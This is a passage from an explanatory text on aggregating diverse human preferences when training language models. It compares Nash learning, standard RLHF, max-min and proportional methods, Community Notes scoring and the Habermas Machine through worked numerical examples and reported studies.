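A cycle also affects Nash learning less than it affects a reward model. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with majorities of 51 to 53%. No scores can represent all these majorities, but Nash learning chooses the fourth response every time. They prove that Nash learning mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner.

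### How much average utility a rule can lose

A rule can be judged by the average utility it gives raters as well as by its majority support. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare training methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

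They assume that each rater's utility u for a response is between 0 and 1, and that the rater prefers a to b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))). As in the noisy elections earlier, a larger k means less noise. They also assume unlimited comparisons and study one prompt at a time, with no generalisation between prompts.

Under these assumptions, Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

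which is close to k/2 when k is large. The proof that it does no worse than this takes three steps.

1. By definition, the Nash policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is k/4. Across the full range of utilities it rises by only σ(k) − 1/2. From this they show that a rater with utilities u and v for two responses prefers the first with a probability of at most 1/2 + (k/4)u − (σ(k) − 1/2)v.
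3. Average this over raters and over the responses of both policies. Since the Nash policy's win rate is at least one half, k/4 times its average utility must be at least σ(k) − 1/2 times the best policy's. The ratio of the two utilities is therefore at most (k/4)/(σ(k) − 1/2), which equals D.

No method can guarantee less than D, at least when each rater makes only one comparison and there are many responses. Suppose k is 5, 11.2% of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. The small group almost always votes for A, and the large group votes against it only slightly more often than not, so the votes on every pair split evenly. A's average utility is 0.112 and every other response's is 0.044, but a method that uses only these votes cannot identify A, so it loses a factor of about 2.5.

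Standard training without a distance penalty picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most D² and grows at least as fast as k. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) later lowered the upper limit to 2D for noisy raters.

| k | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Standard training, 2025 limit | Standard training, 2026 limit |
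|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The older limit is still better when k is below about 3.8. For larger k, the newer result reduces the known advantage of Nash learning to a factor of about two. Every figure gets worse as raters become more consistent, because only the noise in these votes shows how strongly people feel.

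Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper limit for the Copeland rule, and that its distortion also grows about as fast as k. Switching from pooled votes to majority labels therefore does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Part of Nash learning's advantage comes from its use of chance. Any rule that always picks a single winner from majority margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5k/8 when k is large. Rules that use only first choices do much worse. Plurality's distortion can grow exponentially with k if there are enough responses, and the distortion from picking a random rater's favourite grows with the number of responses.

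The gap between Nash learning and standard training is much larger when the policy has to stay near its starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy within the allowed distance, while the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with k. In their example, raters mostly compare responses a and b with a popular response c, and seldom with each other. The fit then ranks b above a because a tiny minority loves b, even though a's average utility is far higher. The starting model almost never writes c, and the distance limit prevents it from learning to, so training moves it to b. This example requires raters to see a very different mix of responses from the one the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two mixes match. Alipour and Goyal's improvement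 does not apply here, since their analysis has no starting model.

Without noise, k is infinite and these guarantees disappear. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies exact rankings instead, and assumes that utilities are weighted sums of a response's features. With d features, the best lottery has a distortion proportional to √d, however many responses there are. The best rule that always picks a single winner has a distortion between d² and d³. All these figures come from worst-case theorems and do not estimate how much utility a deployed model loses.

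### Means, medians and exaggerated ratings

So far, raters have reported their preferences honestly. If a developer asks them directly where on a scale they want the model to be and takes the mean, each rater has a reason to exaggerate. In the running example, the mean is 4.785. If one rater at 9 reports 20 instead, the mean rises by 0.11 to 4.895. If all 40 raters at 9 do so, it rises to 9.185. The median stays at 4.9 in both cases.

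Limiting answers to the range from 0 to 10 would reduce the effect of a single exaggeration to 0.01, but raters would still have an incentive to exaggerate. Under the median, a rater at 9 gains nothing by reporting a higher number, because 9 is already above the median. Reporting a number below 4.9 could only move the median further from 9. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median is strategyproof when positions lie on a single line and raters always prefer positions closer to their own.

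It is important to take the median of the raters' positions, not of their ratings. Suppose each rater gives each response a score equal to minus its distance from the rater's own position. The median score is then −3.9 for the response at 1, −4 for the response at 5 and −4.1 for the response at 9. Choosing the highest median score would select the response at 1, even though the median rater, at 4.9, is closest to the response at 5.

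Raters who only compare pairs can also manipulate the result. An and Du point out that people who understand the rule can do this through the labels they give and the comparisons they choose to make. In the running example, the response at 5 wins the Borda count by 115 points to 105. If 11 of the 45 raters at 1 falsely say they prefer 9 to 5, the response at 5 drops to 104 points and their own favourite wins.

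The same lie backfires under Nash learning if only a few raters tell it. With 11 liars, the response at 9 beats the one at 5 by 51 votes to 49, which creates a cycle. The maximal lottery then gives the response at 5 a probability of 62.5%, the one at 9 31.25% and the one at 1 6.25%. The model's answer is now an average of 5 units from the raters at 1, compared with 4 if they had all been honest. But the lie helps them if more than 15 of them tell it. If all 45 do, their favourite response gets 70% of the probability. Nash learning is harder to manipulate in this case, but it is not strategyproof.

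### A median method for strategic raters

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport their preferences to steer the trained policy. Each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the developer wants to maximize average utility. The researchers prove that two existing methods for diverse raters can be manipulated, and that with one of them a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater does this by pretending to care intensely about a feature nobody values.

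In the worst case, a fully strategyproof method with K raters achieves at most 1/K of the best possible average utility, which is 1% for 100 raters. The proof adapts a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, so it can ignore what almost everyone wants.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie.

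1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Score each policy by the lowest utility it could have, given the margins of error, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step makes the method cautious about policies about which the data contain little information. The method guarantees that the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that rater makes. This guarantee requires each rater's comparisons to cover the whole range of policies that training could produce, because a lie might lead to any of them.

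The loss in average utility is at most about

√(d/K) + K√(d/n)

for d features, K raters and n comparisons per rater, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average. The second comes from estimating each rater's weights. To keep it constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. The factor K remains even if all raters have the same tastes.

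The guarantee also requires that a policy can change each feature without affecting the others, which is unlikely for qualities such as length and detail. The median weight must also approach the mean weight as more raters join, which doesn't happen if opinion is lopsided. A weighted sum has no ideal point in the middle, so if the median rater wants slightly more caution, the best policy under this method is as cautious as possible. The method follows the direction the median rater prefers, but it can take the model far past the position that rater would choose in the spatial model. Kleine Buening and colleagues provide proofs but no experiments.

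### When a median still rewards misreporting

The median's protection also depends on what raters want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models raters who give feedback in repeated rounds and care about their own influence. For each pair of responses, they report the probability that the first is better. The system uses the median report, so a rater has influence only if theirs is the median. If everyone else reports 0.3, someone who believes 0.9 must also report 0.3 to have any influence. In equilibrium, all raters report the same number, which may have nothing to do with what any of them believes.

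Hao and Duan's remedy is to take a weighted average and adjust the weights after each round. The system observes which response users actually preferred, records this as 1 or 0, and multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error of the rater's reports)

where α is a small positive number. Honest reporting gives the smallest expected error. A rater who believes 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 by reporting 0.7, and 0.30 by reporting 1. They prove that the system's average extra error, compared with relying on the best rater from the start, falls to zero over time. With a plain mean or median it need not. Simulations with randomly generated preferences agreed with the proof.

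This remedy suits questions that later events can settle. On a contested question, the scheme checks raters against some users' opinions, so it gives more weight to raters who predict those opinions well. People with unusual views would lose influence even if they reported those views honestly.

### When a bare majority takes everything

The most serious objection to these rules is that they can give a small majority complete control. With 51 raters at 1, nine at 4.9 and 40 at 9, the median, the Copeland rule, the Kemeny rule and unpenalised Nash learning all select the response at 1, which is eight units away from 40% of the raters. If two of the 51 moved to 4.9, all four rules would select the response at 5.

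Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it mixes responses when no Condorcet winner exists. This helps when majorities conflict with one another, but not when a minority loses every comparison to the same majority. A response that wins every comparison by 51 to 49 gets as much probability as one that wins every comparison by 99 to 1.

Standard training doesn't reliably protect a compromise, though. Without a penalty for distance from the starting model, it also puts all the probability on one response, and in the group with 51 raters at 1, the Borda count chooses the same response as the majority rules do. The Borda count does protect a compromise in some cases, such as red in the colour example.

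In practice, the distance penalty softens the result by making the size of the majority matter. Suppose a starting model gives two responses equally often, and each player in the Nash game is penalised by β times its distance from that model. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, its log-odds in the trained policy are (p − 1/2)/β. With β at 0.1, a 51% majority raises its response from 50% to only 52.5%, while a 99% majority raises its response to 99.3%. However, the penalty protects the minority by keeping the policy close to the starting model, which may have favoured one side before any rater voted.

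Whether the majority's choice is also the best on average depends on how fast raters' dissatisfaction grows as an answer moves further from the one they prefer. Even a guarantee about average utility does not protect any particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one method can meet Nash learning's guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. With ten groups, training a separate policy for every combination could require up to 1,024 policies, with little data for each. Picking a random rater's favourite would give each camp a share of the answers proportional to its size, but it has the high distortion that Alipour and Goyal found.

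Majority rules are easiest to defend when different people are in the minority on different prompts, so that those who lose on one prompt win on another. If the same 49% lose every time, a majority rule gives them nothing. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a rule that considers how each group fares.

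## Choose a rule that protects minority groups

A developer who wants to protect minorities first has to decide what counts as protection. It could mean making the worst-off group as well off as possible, giving each group a share of the model's answers that matches its size, or favouring answers that opposing groups both accept. These aims can call for different models, though people often treat them as one.

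The table applies them to the group with 51 raters at 1, nine at 4.9 and 40 at 9. If a model varies its answers, the distances are averages.

| Aim | Answers at 1, 5 and 9 | Distance from raters at 1 | Distance from raters at 4.9 | Distance from raters at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Help the worst-off group | 0%, 100%, 0% | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Give each group its share | 51%, 9%, 40% | 3.56 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
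| Reward agreement between camps | 0%, 100%, 0%, if both accept 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The 40 raters at 9 do worse when they get their exact share of the answers than when every answer is the same compromise, because most of the answers they receive under the first rule match other raters' preferences. A proportional share helps a minority more when the compromise satisfies nobody, as when a text mixes British and American spelling.

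### Help the group that fares worst

The max-min rule scores each response by its value to the group it serves worst. If every rater counts as a group and responses can fall anywhere on the line, the rule selects the minimax centre. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the rule into a training method. The method requires a record of which rater made each comparison, but it infers the groups itself.

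1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' comparisons. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Let the policy write responses, and find the group whose reward model gives them the lowest average score.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Then return to step 4.

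*MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' scores, using the weights that make the highest achievable sum as low as possible. In the example, these weights are one half for each outer camp and zero for the nine raters in between.

With those weights, all three responses have an average distance of 4. A model that always answers 5 therefore ties with one that answers 1 half the time and 9 the other half, since both are an average of 4 units from each outer camp. Max-min training does not guarantee a compromise here, and the penalty for leaving the starting model would break the tie. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the compromise is better, because each outer camp's average dissatisfaction is 16 instead of 32.

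Scores are also hard to compare across groups. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group looks worst off. If each score is minus the distance between rater and response, adding 10 to the scores of the raters at 9 makes that group look well served by every response, and max-min then selects the response at 1. Developers need a common zero point, such as each group's average score for the starting model's answers, and choosing one is a judgment about fairness.

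Chakraborty and colleagues prove that when reward models are linear in a response's features, training on a single reward model must fall short of what is best for a group with distinctive preferences. The minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more unusual.

They first tested their remedy on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using film reviews and simulated raters, 80% of whom preferred the more positive text and 20% the shorter one. Standard training produced positive but long text, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short. This was an easy case because a review can be both, whereas no response in the 51/9/40 example satisfies both outer camps.

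A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of three datasets, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different instructions about what to prefer. After four rounds, the clustering had assigned every simulated rater to the correct group. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, according to each group's preferences. The table shows averages across the three datasets.

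| Training | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ten raters from A for each one from B | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Standard, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows exaggerates the effect of the rule, because the simulated raters used for the clustering came equally from both groups. Standard training on equal numbers from each group is a fairer comparison. Against that baseline, max-min training has an advantage of about four points for group B, or two answers out of the 50 test instructions in each dataset. Max-min training did better for both groups in all three datasets, but balancing the raters accounts for most of the improvement.

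Imbalance between the groups made the standard reward model much less accurate. In one dataset, its accuracy on group B's preferences fell from 70% with equal numbers to 42% at a ratio of ten to one, which is worse than guessing.

A reward model trained only on a small group's judgments has few comparisons to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups, but argues that groups' preferences often reflect common values, so its method learns a representation that the groups share. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also separates the rewards of different preference groups and reports smaller gaps between groups and higher accuracy in a controlled experiment.

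### Reweight the groups during training

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min idea to direct preference optimization by minimising the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, a name that now usually refers to an unrelated algorithm. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a comparison at random. Larger groups come up more often.
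2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by exp(η × L × N/N_g). L is the loss on the comparison, N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the number from that group, and η sets the speed of adjustment.
3. Rescale all the groups' weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the policy on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight times N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for smaller groups coming up less often. A group whose losses stay high gains weight until the policy improves on its comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the process approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss when the policy is log-linear, which includes the case where only the last layer of a language model is trained.

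The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the arbitrary zero point no longer matters. But a high loss does not always mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group's own members split evenly on every pair, its average loss cannot fall below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The weights will keep shifting towards that group even though the model has nothing more to learn from it.

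The method also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer 1 for the first camp and 9 for the other without finding an answer they share. This suits a service that can identify each user's group, but it doesn't determine what the model should tell a user whose group is unknown.

In synthetic tests with two groups, the method reduced the worst group's loss more than ordinary training did. It also did better than reweighting by group size alone, especially when the groups differed in both size and the responses they compared.

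Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. Over five runs, the robust version improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. However, the training pairs left out the preferences of everyone who disagreed with their country's most popular answer, so the method protected countries but not the minorities within them.

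Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective can be too conservative and lower average performance. They found no significant advantage over standard training when the groups had similar amounts of data and were equally hard to learn from. They offer a setting that balances worst-case and average performance, but leave open how to tune it.

### How groups are defined, and how a few raters gain control

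How a developer defines groups can matter as much as the rule. Demographic groups protect a minority opinion only if opinions differ between those groups. Suppose a developer divides the 100 raters by region, and every region has the same mix of 51%, 9% and 40%. All regions then have the same average distance from any given response, so max-min gives the same result as the ordinary average and selects the response at 1. If the developer groups the raters by opinion instead, max-min selects the response at 5.

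Clustering raters by their choices avoids the need for group labels, but someone still has to set the number of clusters. With one cluster, the rule is again the average. With more clusters, a few unusual raters may form their own cluster, which the rule then protects as much as a group of thousands.

This can give one rater a lot of influence. If each rater is treated as a group and one of the 40 raters at 9 moves to 20, that rater becomes the farthest from every response, at 19 units from the response at 1, 15 from the one at 5 and 11 from the one at 9. Max-min therefore selects the response at 9, which 60 of the 100 raters rank last. If the model could take any position, the minimax centre would move from 5 to 10.5, beyond the positions of 99 of the raters. A rater who only pretended to be at 20 would have the same effect.

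Max-min can make the majority much worse off in total to help a few raters, even when no one holds an extreme position. If 99 raters are at 1 and one is at 9, choosing the response at 5 over the one at 1 adds 396 units of distance across the majority and removes four for the remaining rater. Averaging within groups and setting a minimum group size limit the power of a single rater, but a minimum size also leaves smaller groups unprotected. Max-min is easier to defend where the worst outcome is a serious harm than where it is mild annoyance.

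### Give each group its share

Picking a random rater's favourite would give each camp its exact share, but training cannot copy this rule from pooled comparisons, because different populations can produce identical votes. In the 51/9/40 example, 51% prefer 1 to 5, 60% prefer 1 to 9, and 60% prefer 5 to 9. The following 100 raters would vote in exactly the same way:

- 40 rank the responses 1, 9, 5
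- 11 rank them 1, 5, 9
- 40 rank them 5, 9, 1
- 9 rank them 5, 1, 9

In this population, 49 raters put 5 first and nobody puts 9 first. These raters could not all lie on a single line, but a developer who sees only the votes does not know which population produced them.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use the votes to set an upper limit on each group's size instead. Here, a group consists of everyone with the same favourite response, so the developer needs neither labels nor clusters. Let uᵢ be the lowest vote share that response i receives in any two-way contest. Everyone who ranks i first votes for it every time, so their share of the population cannot exceed uᵢ. The trained policy then gives response i with probability

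uᵢ / (sum of all the u values)

| Response | Raters who rank it first | Lowest vote share | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 9% | 49% | 35.0% |
| 9 | 40% | 40% | 28.6% |

The method overestimates support for the compromise, because an acceptable second choice can win as many votes as a favourite. But it guarantees each group's favourite at least 1/(sum of the u values) of that group's share. The sum is 1.40 here, so each favourite gets at least 71% of its group's share. A developer can calculate this minimum from the votes alone.

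The guarantee is perfect when only two responses have any first-choice support and everyone prefers both to the rest, but it can be weak when many responses are serious contenders. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations, where M is the number of responses. With 20 responses, the most a method can guarantee every group is a tenth of its share.

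The rule has four proven properties. Raising a response in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets at least as much probability. Each group receives at least some fraction of its share. A group that makes up a fraction w of the raters cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. Standard training and Nash learning lack the last two properties.

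The last property limits what a group can gain for its favourite, but a group may care about the other answers too. If the 40 raters at 9 falsely rank 1 above 5, the probability of 9 rises from 28.6% to 36.7%. The probability of 1 also rises, to 55%, because the lie weakens support for 5. The lie leaves these raters worse off overall, because their average distance from the model's answers increases from 4.31 to 4.73.

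No rule can both guarantee every group a share and always select the Condorcet winner, because selecting that winner leaves no probability for groups with other favourites. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise by multiplying each uᵢ by exp(s × uᵢ) before rescaling. An s of 0 leaves the original rule unchanged. In the example, an s of 10 gives probabilities of 49%, 38% and 13%, and an s of 100 gives 88%, 12% and almost zero. As s grows without limit, the probability of the majority's response approaches 100%.

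Kim and colleagues compared the rules on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and found that proportionality lowered the win rate, which is how often a rule's choice beat a random film. They also divided the probability each rule gave a film by the share of people who ranked that film first, and recorded the lowest ratio for each rule. Standard training had a win rate of 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, but both had a lowest ratio of zero. The proportional rule had a win rate of only 59.9%, with a lowest ratio of 0.49.

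They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. One test simulated 1,000 people with random preferences among ten colours. The other two used GPT-4.1 to simulate groups that differed in the expertise or style they wanted.

| Test | Training | Beat the starting model | Lowest ratio of probability to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Colours | Direct preference optimization | 85.7% | 0.00 |
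| Expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | Direct preference optimization | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| Style | Direct preference optimization | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The proportional model still gave at least one colour less than a tenth of its share, and on expertise it barely differed from the ordinarily trained model. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak results on expertise and style to GPT-4.1's errors in assigning responses to groups. Training also tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, which works against any rule that depends on a mix of answers.

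The strongest reason to reject proportional training is that it can give bad results even when it works as intended. With exact shares in the 51/9/40 example, the model gives the response at 9 in 40% of its answers, although 60% of raters rank that response last. The average distance over all raters is 3.92, compared with 3.65 if the model always answers 5 and 3.55 if it always answers 1. If 2% of raters like instructions that everyone else considers dangerous, a proportional model would give those instructions one time in fifty. Proportionality makes most sense for matters of taste, where the other groups can easily tolerate an answer they would not have chosen.

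### Reward agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, uses a rule meant to find common ground. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Twitter began testing the feature in 2021 as Birdwatch. Originally, 84% of a note's ratings had to be helpful, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit.

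Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. They count a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predict rater u's rating of note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
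- iₙ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for everything else, and the system ranks notes by it.

The fitting procedure estimates all these numbers from the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. It penalises large values of i more heavily than large values of f, so it attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint before attributing the rest to the note itself. A note that only one side likes gets a large fₙ and a modest iₙ. A note scores highly only if raters who would normally disagree about it rate it well.

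For the 51/9/40 example, suppose each rater marks a response helpful if it is within 4 units of their own position. The nine raters in the middle then give the same marks as the 51 at 1, so the ratings form two camps of 60 and 40. The calculation places these camps at viewpoints of −1 and +1 and leaves out the penalties. The score in the last column is μ + iₙ, the predicted rating from someone with a viewpoint of zero.

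| Response | Camp of 60 | Camp of 40 | Share of helpful ratings | fₙ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful | Unhelpful | 60% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Helpful | Helpful | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | Unhelpful | Helpful | 40% | +0.5 | 0.5 |

The response at 1 doesn't score higher for having the larger camp's support. But this depends on placing zero exactly halfway between the camps. If zero were at the raters' average viewpoint, the scores for 1 and 9 would be 0.6 and 0.4, the same as their shares of helpful ratings. So the protection against a large camp depends on both the formula and how the fit sets zero.

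It also matters whether both camps find the compromise acceptable or merely less bad than the alternative. If raters accepted responses only within 3.95 units, nine of them would mark the compromise, 5, as helpful. It would score lowest of the three, but max-min would still select it. Community Notes can show no note in such a case, but a chatbot usually has to give an answer.

Wojcik and colleagues developed the method on data from the first 45 weeks, in which 7,544 raters gave about 161,000 ratings to 15,368 notes. In survey experiments, people with different political affiliations found the selected notes helpful, and the notes improved their understanding of misleading posts. On Twitter, people who saw the notes were less likely to share the posts. This evidence comes from real users, but it concerns short factual notes and does not show what would happen if a developer trained a language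 model on the score.

The score protects only groups whose disagreement shows up in the viewpoint terms. If a small minority differs from both main camps on some other issue, those terms may barely capture its disagreement, and its objections then count as ordinary unhelpful ratings. Waiting for agreement also takes time. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, links criticism of slow notes to a new scoring method that X announced as a pilot in November 2025. Meta's *Community Notes* has brought a similar system to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and uses people's past ratings as one clue to whether they hold different views.

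### Write a statement the whole group can accept

A language model can write new answers that people with different views might accept, instead of choosing among existing ones. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) tested this at DeepMind with 3,211 people in Britain, divided into 746 small groups. Members of each group wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A model with 70 billion parameters then proposed 16 statements, and a reward model predicted from each person's opinion how much they would agree with each statement.

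To choose a statement, they combined the predictions with a formula from welfare economics. For n people with predicted agreement u₁ to uₙ, it is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people who are worse off. When α is 0, the formula gives the mean. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest value in the group.

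Applying it to the 51/9/40 example requires positive utilities, so let each rater's utility be 10 minus the distance.

| Response | α = 0 | α = 1 | α without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6.45** | 5.02 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.35 | **6.28** | **6.0** |
| 9 | 5.55 | 4.20 | 2.0 |

Even an α of 0.1 moves the choice from 1 to 5, so a developer can protect a minority without adopting full max-min. This result depends on the utility scale.

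With real groups, the choice of α made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared statements chosen by the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, and no rule beat the others on the measure it maximizes. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by the mean left the least satisfied person happier than statements chosen by the minimum, the rule meant to help that person. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already raised agreement among dissenters. The rule also matters less when every candidate is already a compromise. All 16 of their candidates were attempts at consensus, whereas the example includes two responses that are each ideal for one camp.

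The main version of the system used the mean. The people whose opinions it combined preferred its statements to those from the same model given only a prompt more than 70% of the time. The system's statement that a participant liked best also beat the best human opinion in 65% of comparisons, although the people who wrote those opinions were not trying to find a consensus.

About half the questions divided the group. On these, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with 41% of the time, compared with 34% for the prompted model. People whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed less with the result, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the statements did reflect the particular opinions supplied.

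### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, extended this work into a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It adds a round of criticism after participants rank several draft statements. They write objections to the winner, and the model produces revised drafts for another vote. The experiments had 5,734 participants.

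The later system also combines predictions differently. It turns each person's predicted agreement into a ranking of the drafts and holds a simulated election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the project, gives the Schulze method as an example of the voting rule used. Rankings are preferable, according to the essay, because they avoid comparing how strongly different people feel and leave people less to gain by exaggerating. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

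But the Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. In the 51/9/40 example, it would select response 1. Any protection for minorities in the Habermas Machine has to come from the drafts and the criticism, because the vote follows the majority.

In practice, the statements did reflect minority views. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place opinions and statements on a scale between the two sides of each question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%. After the criticism, the weight rose to 36%. In a separate comparison, however, outside readers saw no significant difference between the machine's first drafts and human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority's view.

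Across the 75 groups in that comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

The discussions also made groups less divided. Group agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of members who agreed and disagreed with a position, rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When 372 other participants only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change, so exposure to other views does not explain the effect. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests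 that the mediation mattered more than the use of AI.

A group can become less divided because its minority gives way, so reducing division does not always protect the minority. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32% of the discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no link between these shifts in opinion and how many of the statements leaned towards the majority.

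They repeated the process with 200 people selected to represent the British population. Agreement rose by a similar amount, and opinions across groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

Later commentary has focused on how far these results extend. *Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic debate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that if the reward model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, they lose influence in the simulated votes even though every vote counts equally. It suggests letting participants see and correct the model's predictions.

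It also warns that seeking approval from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. To avoid this, it proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. This would make each step easier to check, but it could remove a minority's view early. If four people at every table hold the same view and the other six outvote them, a position with 400 supporters reaches the next round only if the tables' statements accommodate it.

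## Allow for what training does to the combined score

The response with the highest combined score can still be rare in the trained model's answers if the starting model seldom wrote it. If training strongly favors high scores, a response that scores only slightly higher than the others can displace all of them.

### From scores to probabilities

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, π(y) the policy's probability and r(y) the score. The objective of standard training, the average score minus the distance penalty, is

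Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

1. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β.
2. At the best policy, this rate is the same for every response. If it were not, moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective.
3. So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, which gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

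where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a theorem about ideal training, in which the policy can take any form and the optimiser finds the best one. A response that the starting model never writes stays at zero however high its score, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Only score differences divided by β matter, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

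The running example has 45 raters at 1, 15 at 4.9 and 40 at 9. The Bradley-Terry fit gave the responses at 1, 5 and 9 scores of 0.068, 0.203 and −0.271. The table shows the resulting policies, with probabilities in the same order.

| Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
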